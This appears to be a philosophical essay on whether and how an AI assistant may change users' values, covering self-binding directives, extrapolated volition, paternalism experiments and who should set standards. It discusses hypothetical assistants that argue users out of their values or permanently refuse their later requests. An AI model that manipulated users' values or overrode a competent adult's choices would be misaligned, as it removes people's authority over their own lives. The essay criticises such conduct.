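Whether an assistant is entitled to change someone's values depends partly on how the change comes about. A trial showing that people who took its advice ended up richer and happier would therefore not be enough to establish that it was entitled to change them. A change to Mara's values might be legitimate because she agreed to it beforehand, because she approves of it afterwards, or because she changed her mind for reasons she could assess.

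### Agreeing beforehand

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen and still get home, and orders them to ignore him if he asks for release. When he hears the song he does ask, and they row on.

Few people think Ulysses' crew wronged him by keeping him tied to the mast, but several things make his case easy. He had predicted that he would demand to be untied, and he knew what would cause it. The song gave him no good reason to steer for the rocks. Its effect wore off once the ship had passed, and he again agreed with the order he had given.

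Parfit's Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a harder case. A young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

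Parfit thought the wife might reasonably believe that the older man could not release her, since she had made her promise to the younger one. This fits his view that a person's survival consists in psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can weaken over a lifetime. But the nobleman's change doesn't wear off as the song's effect does, and his earlier self never returns to thank his wife. He may also have good reasons for changing, such as something he has learned about farming or politics.

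Suppose instead that a young landowner despised the peasants, feared that age would soften him, and made his wife promise to refuse if he ever asked to give them land. Few readers would want her to keep that promise. Their sympathy for the socialist must come largely from approving of his ideals, so a wish doesn't gain authority just by coming first.

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asked it to order fast food anyway. She may have a craving that will pass by bedtime. But her health may have improved, or she may have decided that eating only healthy food isn't worth it. She could type the same message in each case, so the assistant can't tell from the message alone which one applies.

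*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a legal article about personal data, uses experiments on commitment to distinguish two reasons why people's choices change over time, temptation and uncertainty. People who know they will face temptation value ways of binding themselves, such as leaving their credit cards at home when they go to a casino. People who are unsure about the future prefer to stay flexible. Ulysses faced only temptation, whereas Alice probably faces both. An instruction with no exceptions would therefore protect her from her cravings but make no allowance for anything she learns.

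### Which self has authority?

People also face this problem without AI. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a philosophical essay on big decisions, describes someone deciding whether to become a parent who expects that having a child would change their values. They could decide by their present values or by those they will have when they live with the result, and the two may disagree.

Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, applies the problem to AI assistants. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 essay on "egonomics", which treats a person as several selves who share a body but don't always share preferences. One self resolves to diet and another eats ice cream at midnight. Even a perfectly loyal assistant that obeys the latest instruction therefore sides with whichever self gave it. Schrage thinks a standing instruction gets its authority from the conditions in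 which the person wrote it, including reflection, distance from temptation and a willingness to let later outcomes count against it, rather than from a sovereign self that stands above the others.

Those conditions favour the self who makes the plan over the self who has to live with it. Alice may be free of temptation on Sunday because she has just eaten, and she may have forgotten how tired she gets by Thursday. Schrage's sample instructions for an assistant allow for this. The latest instruction doesn't automatically take priority, but the user also authorises herself to "learn, reconsider and reverse" her earlier decisions. When she contradicts a commitment, the assistant shows her the conflict and asks whether an assumption, her criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal over 5%, and at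 eleven at night she tells it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her, without complying or refusing.

Alice might answer that her doctor is pleased with her test results, which would be a clear case of revision. But she might say that nothing has changed and she would like a burger. If competent people have authority over their own lives, as Feinberg held, then Alice has as much authority on Thursday as she had on Sunday, and wanting a burger is a good enough reason to eat one. Her Sunday instruction justifies asking her about the burger and perhaps delaying it, but hardly justifies refusing it permanently. A permanent refusal would be easier to defend if she had lost the capacity to decide.

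People bind their competent future selves with mortgages and employment contracts, but a contract usually protects someone who has relied on it, and that person can release the signer. Nobody else is relying on Alice's diet. The assistant made its promise to her, so she would normally be the one who could release the assistant from it. Some courts won't enforce earlier agreements between partners about embryos, surrogacy or parentage, on the ground that the person has since changed in ways that matter legally and deserves protection from their earlier choices. If choices about parenthood are too central to a person for an old agreement to govern, the same may be true of choices about what to value.

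Developers already have to take a position on this when they test their models. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tests whether a language model drops a user's long-term goal when she expresses a conflicting immediate preference. It counts a response as giving in if, for example, the model supports the preference or plays down what the goal requires. This test catches an assistant that tells people what they want to hear, but in Alice's case it would also penalize one that correctly understood that she no longer held the goal.

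### What people with bipolar disorder say about binding themselves

Some of the best evidence about self-binding comes from psychiatry. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression and usually recover between them, so many know from experience which treatments they will refuse when ill. They can use a self-binding directive to instruct clinicians in advance to treat them despite that refusal.

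Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. It asked whether it was a good idea for someone's advance care plan to be binding even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents with a diagnosis, 77% said yes, 13% were undecided and 10% said no. Among the 565 who gave a usable explanation, 82% were in favour, 7% undecided and 12% against. Support was higher in this group because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answers (31% did so, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents).

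Of the supporters who explained their view, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as earlier treatment or lower risk, although ethicists usually defend these directives on those grounds.

About half of the 65 objectors had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date. Two in five thought their thinking was still valid when they were ill, and two in five objected that overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive against it. By signing one, this person would give up a part of life that they valued and their doctor did not.

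The survey doesn't show what most people with bipolar disorder think. Only 5.61% of those on the mailing list completed it or a parallel questionnaire for carers, and people already interested in planning their care were probably more likely to respond. Most of those who explained their answers were white British women, and most were well educated. The question also began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", much like the wording that Sugden criticised in Sunstein's survey. Still, 62% of those who gave explanations had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained, so many of them knew what they were agreeing to.

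They were also agreeing to something narrower than Alice's instruction. Most assumed that a directive would apply only once they could no longer make treatment decisions. Gergel and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed enforcing directives even against people who still can, and call this the most controversial model. The survey therefore gives little support for an assistant holding a competent adult to an old resolution.

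The Netherlands has given self-binding directives legal force since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most thought that directives gave patients more control. Directives also let clinicians step in before a patient became dangerous enough to meet the usual legal test. Sometimes reminding patients of what they had written persuaded them to accept treatment without enforcement.

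The interviewees also described directives failing. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", which she found hard to tell from the beginning of mania. Another had asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward learned of her directive only a week later. In one case everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment immediately, but the authorisation didn't arrive within the expected three days, and a crisis can develop faster than that. Very few Dutch patients have completed a directive.

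Everyone van Melle and colleagues interviewed had a directive, had worked with patients who had one, or was an expert on the policy, so their overall approval is unsurprising. Their complaints are more informative, because they come from people who want the system to work.

### Approving afterwards

Parents often defend strictness by predicting that the child will thank them one day, and gratitude can be good evidence that an intervention was justified. A man whose friend drags him off the wrong train still wants to go where he was going, so he is grateful by the standards he already had. Similarly, someone who recovers from mania and is glad that doctors treated her has returned to an outlook she had before the episode. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified.

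An assistant that removed Mara's generosity would also remove the outlook that would have led her to object. Her approval afterward would be an effect of the override, like her larger savings.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only to the extent that it follows good changes more often than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people whose judgment an intervention leaves alone approve of 90% of the changes that are good for them and 30% of the changes that are bad. Approval then triples the odds that a change was good. If an assistant can win approval for 90% of changes of either kind, approval doesn't alter the odds. This is why a person's thanks can be strong evidence when an intervention left their judgment alone, but worthless when it changed their character.

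This difficulty affects the classifier in *Who's in Charge?*. Its instructions for spotting distorted values excluded "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's view and feels that the result represents her own values. The exclusion is sensible because people do learn from conversations, but a user whose values an assistant had skilfully replaced might write the same things as a user who had learned.

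### Would people who were never altered approve?

Someone could try to repair the test by asking a judge whom the assistant hasn't influenced. The ideal judge would be Mara as she would have become without the assistant, which is roughly the standard behind the natural shifts objective in Carroll and colleagues' model. Nobody can interview that Mara, but researchers could approximate her. They could give an assistant to a random half of a large group, describe the resulting changes to the other half, and ask whether they would have wanted to change in those ways.

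The assistant could not have produced these people's approval, which removes the main defect. But they would be judging the change by the outlook it was supposed to improve. Someone who has never learned to enjoy jazz may see no point in listening to it for weeks. The women Nussbaum describes had accepted their conditions until a government programme made them dissatisfied, and neighbours the programme never reached might have seen little reason to want it. Requiring the approval of unaltered people would block some of the best education along with the manipulation.

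Other people's approval also can't substitute for Mara's. If most of the comparison group would like to be thriftier, that shows what people like her tend to want, but she may be an exception.

Their answers would be more useful as a warning. If a change appeals only to people who have undergone it, a developer should look for other evidence before counting their satisfaction as a success. If people who haven't undergone it also approve, the developer has a much stronger case, but should still ask Mara.

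### Changing one's mind for reasons

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. Legitimacy in this sense depends on how someone came to hold a value, regardless of whether the value is good.

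Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make her love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm keeps showing videos of it, and a few weeks later is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, but most people would find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's alarming.

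Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to leave. Finley, who was not looking for anything and watched what a company had commercial reasons to show, falls somewhere between them. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

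One objection to the criterion is that some worthwhile changes don't allow people to stop halfway. A person might sensibly cross a rope bridge even if turning back would be dangerous. Ammann grants that the criterion would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, and accepts this loss because the alternatives seem riskier. Ulysses can't correct his course either, but the ropes restrain his body without changing his values, so he can judge the arrangement as soon as the crew unties him.

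In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes that AI should change people's minds as philosophical discussion does. He gives the example of someone who thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor asks them about a woman who looks at her watch at noon and reads twelve o'clock, not realising that the watch has stopped. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people say that she doesn't know the time, and so they revise their view of knowledge. Koralus argues that the new view is their own, even though the tutor raised the question, because they reached it by judging the case themselves.

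More generally, he thinks that we aim for judgments that would stay the same whatever further relevant questions we considered. He calls this state erotetic equilibrium, after the Greek for questioning. A question that helps us reach it leaves our autonomy intact, whoever asks it. A food delivery app that announces the most popular dish doesn't help, because a hurried customer may order it from a fear of missing out that would go away on reflection. A good philosophy tutor does help, by making sure that students consider the main questions in an area, and a beginner may never find out what the tutor believes.

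An AI food journal called Rebite has produced something like this on a small scale. *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* (2026) describes a user who had thought that losing weight was her priority. The journal showed her how her goals conflicted and left her to resolve the conflict, and she ranked heart health first and weight loss second.

People's values also change without reasons of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation and drift alongside learning and reflection. Grief changes what people care about, and so does having children. If only changes through argument were legitimate, many ordinary changes like these would be illegitimate. Requiring argument makes more sense for anyone who deliberately tries to change someone else's values. An assistant that noticed Mara becoming less generous as she grew older would have no duty to stop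 it, and Ammann counts preventing legitimate change as a wrong too.

### When the assistant argues far better than you do

Suppose Mara's assistant argues far better than she does. It never lies or threatens, and she can end a conversation whenever she likes. After a month of evening talks, she concludes that her generosity was a mistake.

The change looks legitimate by Ammann's criterion, since nobody weakened her ability to stop. But she would have stopped only if she had begun to doubt where the conversations were leading. If an assistant could answer every doubt as it arose, she would never want to stop, though she would still be free to.

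Koralus' test has a similar gap. Mara's new view survives every question the assistant has raised and every one she can think of. Yet if the assistant had spent the month defending generosity, she might have reached the opposite view and found it just as stable. Koralus accepts that a tutor and a student can disagree while both are in equilibrium. If the tutor is skilful enough to lead the student to either view, stability under questioning does not show that the student chose between them.

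Koralus anticipates part of this objection. Because a sophist can ask the same questions as a philosopher, he requires that the assistant aim to support the user's own search. That excludes an assistant that set out to make Mara thrifty. But Mara can't observe the assistant's aim, and even an honest tutor steers, because, as he says, the tutor's own view guides which questions come up.

A more direct test is whether the assistant could have talked her into the opposite view just as easily. If it could, her new view mostly reflects the side the assistant took, but if it could persuade her of only one view, her own judgment contributed to the change. Teng and colleagues moved moral ratings up or down depending on which way they had told their chatbot to argue. This suggests some reason for concern, but they used different scenarios for the two directions, so they didn't show that anyone would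 have moved both ways on the same question.

The imbalance in skill matters less where Mara can check the argument. A great mathematician can properly convince a student with a proof if the student can follow each line and would catch a false step. Mara can also check whether a friend repaid her, but she has no comparable way to check a claim about how much friendship is worth. On that question, a skilled arguer's advantage may lie in choosing which memories to bring up and describing them well.

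She could protect herself by asking a second assistant, from another company, to make the best case for generosity before she acted. Koralus recommends competing systems, though mainly for innovation and choice. Two very persuasive assistants might leave her undecided, but then she would keep the values she had. She could also wait before acting. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns only temporarily, so a shift of that kind would have time to fade. Waiting would be less useful against lasting changes like those in Teng and colleagues' study, which seemed to persist for at least two weeks.

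*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), a philosophical paper on personalised AI advisers, recommends "co-reasoning". The user takes part in every decision, and the adviser points out gaps between her stated values, the values she aspires to and her behaviour. This would make it harder for the adviser to hijack her values, but the imbalance between them would remain because the adviser would still choose which gaps to mention.

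### What a self-binding arrangement with an AI would need

Approval given afterwards is unreliable, and Mara can't always tell whether an argument is sound or just persuasive. Advance agreement is still useful if its terms make up for what the person couldn't foresee. Alice's instruction had no such terms. The table compares it with a version that would be easier to defend, using illustrative details.

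| Term | Alice's instruction | A more defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refuse all unhealthy food | Don't order from these four takeaways after 8 p.m. |
| Expiry | None | Ends after three months unless she renews it |
| Revocation | None | She can cancel at any time, with effect after 24 hours |
| Outside check | The assistant decides what the instruction covers | A friend she has chosen can settle disputes and lift the block |

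A narrow scope leaves the assistant less to interpret. Alice's original wording leaves it to decide whether a birthday cake counts. The Dutch interviewees thought specific directives were easier to apply than vague ones. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act through people's accounts, argues that authorisation should be explicit and specific to a task, so that permission for one task doesn't carry over to another.

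The scope should also cover actions rather than wants. If Mara asked the assistant to block loans above a certain sum, she could later lift the block. But if she asked it to make her less generous, each success would weaken the generosity that might have led her to call it off. On Feinberg's view she may agree to that, but the assistant should then work in steps small enough for her to judge each one before the next, and stop if she refuses to continue.

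An expiry date deals with drift, which worried both the British respondents and the Dutch interviewees. It also suits people whose goals have changed. When Rebite reinterpreted old food records after users changed their goals, some wanted to discard the records and start afresh. "If my goal has changed, I don't care what I ate in the past," one said. Renewing the instruction every few months would be a small burden for Alice if she still wanted it, and if she forgot, she would only return to the situation she was in before she gave it.

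Revocation is the hardest term to get right. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of tools that help people limit their screen time, reports that stronger enforcement generally works better. Apple's Screen Time lets users easily ignore the app limits they set. If Alice could cancel a block in one tap, it would do little against a craving, but if she could never cancel it, the assistant would be treating her like the nobleman. A delay is a reasonable compromise because cravings tend to be shorter than changes of mind. If she still wants to cancel the next day, the assistant should cancel the block without asking her to justify herself.

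Illness needs a different rule. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, explain that patients cannot revoke a psychiatric directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it, because it would then fail when they needed it. They can revoke it once they have recovered the capacity to decide. An assistant shouldn't extend this rule to competent users by treating a strong craving or an unwise loan as an illness.

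Revocation also has to work technically. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) cites research in which an AI agent's memory lost a revocation, so the cancelled permission stayed in force. *Delegation Rights* recommends that cancelling should stop any automated action already under way. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that users should be able to override a machine's objection to their commands. Alice has asked for the reverse, so developers need to mark a self-binding instruction like hers as a deliberate exception, and the assistant needs a clear record that she asked for it.

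Without the outside check, the assistant itself would enforce the instruction, interpret it and judge whether Alice was fit to cancel it. Schrage's agent would report its own departures from its instructions, but a faulty agent might not report them accurately. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reviewed incidents in which agents had gone wrong. It found that users had almost no way to limit an agent except by shutting it down, and that the controls that did work were outside the conversation with it. For psychiatric directives, the people Potthoff and colleagues interviewed wanted more than one psychiatrist to assess capacity.

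The check has to be quick as well as independent. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that a patient's trusted contact and psychiatrist should be able to apply together to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. For a takeaway order, the check doesn't have to be a judge, but it must be someone who can answer the phone. Alice should choose that person and be free to replace them, because relatives can be part of the problem. One British respondent who rejected directives described a "very controlling" family and found the idea of being bound by a directive for ever daunting.

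Someone other than the assistant should also review the arrangement when Alice first makes it. If the assistant had spent weeks persuading her to sign, it would have produced her advance agreement in much the same way as it might produce her later approval. If a dispute arises and nobody can reach the person she chose, the block should lapse when the delay ends. Otherwise, a competent adult could lose control of her own decisions because a friend was unavailable.

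## Who should set the standard of correctness?

The friend who settles Alice's disputes with her assistant only has to work out what Alice asked for, but anyone who calls Mara's generosity a flaw needs a standard to judge it by. Six parties could claim to set that standard: Mara as she is now, Mara as she would be with more knowledge and reflection, experts, a democratic majority, the company that built her assistant, and the assistant itself.

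### Mara as she is now

Mara lives with the results of her choices and can say today what she thinks of them. Any other judge has to guess what is good for her or substitute its own idea of it.

The main objection to using a person's present opinion as the standard is that people are sometimes wrong about themselves and later find out. If Mara's present opinion were enough to make her generosity correct, she could never discover that she had been too generous, because each opinion would be correct while she held it. Her opinion also depends on how someone asks, since she might accept a one-year delay to her house when asked one way and a two-year delay when asked another.

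Her defenders can reply, as Waldron did about wrongdoing, that a right to decide includes a right to be wrong. If Mara realized she had been mistaken about her own character, she could use the same authority to change it. This reply gives a reason not to overrule her, but it doesn't explain what she would be mistaken about.

### Mara with more knowledge and reflection

Yudkowsky wanted a standard that could correct people without giving them somebody else's values. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, introduces his proposal with an example in which a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. You have extrapolated your friend's volition, meaning that you have imagined what your friend would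 decide, in their own way, with better information.

Yudkowsky extrapolates a person in three ways. The extrapolated person knows more facts and predicts results more accurately. She also considers more arguments and better judges which are valid, so someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Finally, the extrapolated person understands herself better and has somewhat more self-control. A man may think he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness, but drop the idea if he could see how bitter he feels towards people who wear them.

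The proposal answers the worry that a powerful AI could impose its makers' mistaken values on later generations. If the ancient Greeks had told a superintelligence what to aim for, they might have included a glorious death in battle. We could repeat the mistake by programming in today's liberal democratic values, because we might want to adjust our definition of them after a little more discussion. The Greeks also could not have just told the machine to do what is right, since a machine needs a question it can compute. Instead, they could have asked it what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

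The proposal also covers cases where an AI changes the goals people judge it by. Arbital compares judging what is right to counting apples. A pill that changes how many apples you see doesn't change how many are on the table, and a pill that made you want to commit murder wouldn't make murder right. Your actual mind at the time, before anyone alters it, sets the standard. Mara's assistant therefore couldn't make thrift correct for her by making her thrifty. It would have to work out what the generous Mara would have concluded.

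The main difficulty is deciding how to extrapolate a person's values. Some inputs might change her mind without giving her any reason, as brainwashing does, so the procedure has to admit only arguments that meet conditions she would endorse. Arbital leaves unsettled which parts of a person should control the others. With more self-control, Mara might be better at resisting her friends' pleas, or better at resisting the urge to ignore them. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, which raises a related doubt about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's version of the procedure for humanity as a whole.

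Suppose someone solved these problems and found that the reflective Mara would lend half as much. It still isn't obvious why the actual Mara should obey a version of herself she has never been. When you bring your friend lemonade, they can still say they would rather have water. You extrapolated to fill a gap in their request, which gives you no right to ignore a refusal. Similarly, a bank that could predict perfectly that Mara would accept a mortgage after reading the terms would still need her signature.

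Defenders can reply that the reflective Mara's verdict is evidence about what Mara cares about, because she started from Mara's own values. According to Arbital, a trustworthy AI that ran the extrapolation would be telling people something true about what is right. This is a good reason for Mara to listen. But if the reflective Mara reached her view through facts and arguments, the assistant can offer them to the actual Mara. It has grounds to act on the prediction alone only when there is no time to ask her, as when a fraudster is about to receive her savings.

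### Experts

A financial adviser knows more about debt than Mara does. *Expert Paternalism*, a law review article, argues that experts decide better than laypeople even when both have similar biases.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that experts know enough to correct people's choices. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) adapts an argument that Friedrich Hayek made against socialist planning. Hayek granted that a planner who knew every firm's costs and every customer's wants could design an efficient economy, but he argued that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, many of whom couldn't put it into words. Rizzo and Whitman argue that officials who want to improve people's choices by those people's own standards need six kinds of knowledge.

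| What the planner must know | What this could mean for Mara |
|---|---|
| Her true preferences | How much she would give up for her friends if she made no errors |
| The size of her biases | How far she overestimates her friends' reliability |
| What she already does about them | Whether she has a private rule against lending twice to someone who hasn't repaid |
| How her biases interact | Whether her trust in friends offsets an exaggerated fear of strangers |
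| How her self-control would respond | Whether she would stop checking for herself once someone else blocked bad loans |
| How people differ | Whether a rule that suits her would harm other customers |

Each kind of knowledge is hard to get. An outsider who sees someone eating dessert on Saturday may think she has broken her diet, when her diet allows dessert at weekends. A tax on sugary drinks may cut sales without making anyone thinner, because people may get the calories elsewhere. People can also have opposite biases. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of participants were biased towards having money now and 37% towards having it later. A policy that pushed everyone to save more would worsen the larger group's bias.

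Sunstein replied that some planners might know more than the people choosing and might not share their biases. Rizzo and Whitman object that he is assuming the problem has been solved. But an AI assistant strengthens Sunstein's reply. It can study Mara instead of an average customer, notice her private rules and measure how often her friends repay her, so it could overcome much of the difficulty caused by differences between people.

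It would still lack the first item in the table. As with the students and their mugs, inconsistent choices don't show which preference is correct. *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* (Whitman and Rizzo, 2015) argues that even if such inconsistency were irrational, paternalists would not be justified in treating one preference as the true one. So although experts can judge which of two loans costs less, they can't judge how much Mara should care about her friends.

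### Whose preferences do interveners follow?

Rizzo and Whitman predict that planners who lack this knowledge will tend to substitute their own preferences. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people behave when they can restrict what strangers may choose. In 2018 they recruited 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne as "choice architects". Each architect saw several menus of three options, and each option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later. The architect decided which options a future participant would have, and had to leave at least one. This is one of the menus, with the share of architects who withheld each option:

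| Option | Paid that day | Paid in six months | Total | Architects who withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 | 6.0% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | €13 | 9.3% |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 | €6 | 32.0% |

Across the four main menus, architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything, while 45% removed only impatient options and consistently imposed a minimum of patience.

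The design ruled out several innocent explanations for removing options. Architects could write the participant a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove it to express an opinion. Their own pay didn't depend on what they allowed. They also couldn't spare anyone the strain of resisting temptation, because participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available. Architects generally believed that their restrictions helped.

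The choice architects seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, rather than only wanting to protect people from the pull of immediate money, which is a recognised bias. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment in a menu by a week, so that nobody could have money at once, the architects imposed slightly more patience. They did consider the participants' own feelings to some extent, since they restricted people who were unhappy about being impatient much more than people who were content with it.

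Architects who were more patient in their own choices imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what we would see from paternalists who know their own weakness and want to save others from it. Such people would take the tempting option themselves and remove it for everyone else. Architects also wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would, so patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to change about the same share of choices, even though the patient ones imposed stricter limits.

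Assuming that others resemble you is reasonable when you know nothing else about them, and the architects usually knew very little. The sums were small and the architects weren't trained advisers. But the pattern also appeared outside the laboratory game. When Ambuehl and colleagues asked the same people about taxing alcohol in another jurisdiction, those who drank less were more in favour of the tax. Projection is a problem for every outside judge of Mara's character, including the people who write her assistant's instructions. A frugal designer could easily see her lending as a defect and sincerely believe that she would agree.

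### A democratic majority

Majority voting gives every citizen an equal say and lets people remove those who govern badly, which neither experts nor companies offer. When people disagree about values and nobody can prove the others wrong, voting is a familiar way to reach a decision that the losers can accept.

Some evidence suggests what a majority would decide about overriding people. Björn Bartling, one of the economists who measured how much people value making their own decisions, later studied whether people would let others make mistakes. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 14,000 people recruited from the general population of the United States.

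In the first, 8,004 participants each made one decision about a stranger who was due a bonus. The stranger could have $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. The stranger wanted the gamble because they had the odds wrong, but would have preferred the $4 if they had known the true odds. The participant knew all this. Bartling and colleagues gave half the participants the option to impose the $4, and the other half the option to tell the stranger the true odds before the stranger chose.

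| Why the stranger was mistaken | Imposed the $4 | Told the stranger the odds |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger miscalculated | 33.5% | 85.9% |
| The stranger received wrong information | 30.0% | 87.5% |

Both interventions left the stranger with the $4, so people who cared only about the result should have been equally willing to use either. No participant could choose between the two. About two thirds of those who could impose the $4 refused, even though they knew that the stranger would make the mistake. Whether the stranger was to blame for the mistake made little difference, and Republicans decided much as others did.

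Some people might have refused because they thought the gamble was better, since it pays $5 on average. In the second experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore required some participants to pick an option for the stranger. About 70% picked the $4. From the combined results, they estimated that 35.4% of Americans would override the stranger's choice to give the stranger what they wanted, and 34.4% would inform the stranger but not override them. Another 17.5% cared only about the stranger's welfare but thought the gamble served it better, so they would do neither. About 13% of people did not fit any of these types.

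On this evidence, most Americans would let Mara's assistant tell her what friends had repaid, but most would oppose letting it block her loans. Those opponents would include people who value her freedom and people who think lending is good for her, so they might no longer be a majority if the second group changed its mind. Voters might be more willing to intervene when someone could lose their life rather than a few dollars.

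The main objection to letting a majority set the standard is that this kind of decision isn't the majority's business. Mara's lending mostly affects her and her friends. Strangers voting on it would probably project their own habits, as the architects did, so a majority in favour of thrift would be no better placed to judge her than one frugal neighbour.

Defenders can answer that a majority could decide what AI systems may do to people and let each person decide how to live. Voters can require surgeons to obtain consent without voting on who should have an operation. *Positive Alignment* suggests that assemblies of citizens chosen by lot should bring out disagreements about values without forcing a worldwide majority view on everyone. Such rules would need protection from the AI systems they govern, because voters could not correct an AI that altered their minds, as the God Machine would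 alter the minds of its assembly.

### The company that builds the assistant

When Mara asks her assistant to send out a loan, it has to do something, and its developer chooses the default. The developer can also test the system, repair it and answer in court for damage. These are reasons for the developer to set some limits, especially on what its product may do to people.

They are weaker reasons for letting it judge anyone's character. A company that earns money from Mara's savings or attention has a financial interest in which of her traits it calls flaws. *Positive Alignment*, which researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote with academics, says that AI development suffers from a "democratic deficit" because a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. An architect in the Cologne experiment who projected her own ideals could affect one participant,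 but a developer who did the same could affect millions of users and might never learn which of them objected.

Companies can reply that they consult the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had a demographically representative group of 1,000 people draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles was less biased than a comparable one and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its rules that respondents disagreed with. It also rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for customised political content. That may have been wise, but the company still decided which public opinions to accept.

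### The AI itself

An AI might eventually judge human character better than any person. It could know more than the experts, have no money at stake, and apply the same principles to everyone. If it were far wiser than we are, refusing its corrections might look like a child's refusal to leave a busy road.

The objection is that intelligence doesn't determine what a mind counts as a flaw. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this point about AI systems that might learn to rewrite themselves. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably become more dangerous, not kinder. People who start using a drug sometimes no longer want to stop. Any mind that edits itself will correct what it currently regards as a flaw, so an AI with strange drives would use those drives to decide which of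 them to keep.

The same reasoning applies when an AI judges a person. An assistant that valued saving above everything would see Mara's generosity as a defect, and one that valued self-sacrifice above everything would see her house fund as one. Greater intelligence would make each assistant better at finding what it considered defects. We also couldn't expect argument to make them agree. Arbital gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which could remain unmoved by moral arguments without making any error in reasoning.

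People who want AI to be aligned disagree about whether an aligned superintelligence would ever override people. A common view is that only a badly built AI would do so, and that an aligned one could explain in simple terms why remaking someone against her will does not help her, though nobody can yet give that explanation. But Yudkowsky's proposal would have an AI act on what people would want after reflection, which may differ from what they want now.

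The rejoinder is still useful as a warning. Overriding a competent adult is rarely justified, and mistakes about what she values are common, so if Mara's assistant concludes that it should remove her generosity without her agreement, it has probably misjudged her or has the wrong aims. Its developers could treat that conclusion as a sign of a fault and have the assistant report it instead of acting on it.

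### Choosing a standard needs a standard

The six judges can't settle among themselves who should set the standard. If we choose experts because they make the most accurate forecasts, we have already decided that accurate forecasting is what a good judge of character needs. Someone else might choose judges for their holiness or for the votes they received. We need a further standard to choose among these criteria, and whatever justifies that standard will need justifying too.

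*Positive Alignment* accepts that any attempt to align AI adopts a cultural point of view, because there is no "view from nowhere", and that many people will think the attempt falls short or does harm. Even individual agency, free thinking and physical safety, which seem uncontroversial to many people, have opponents in some cultures.

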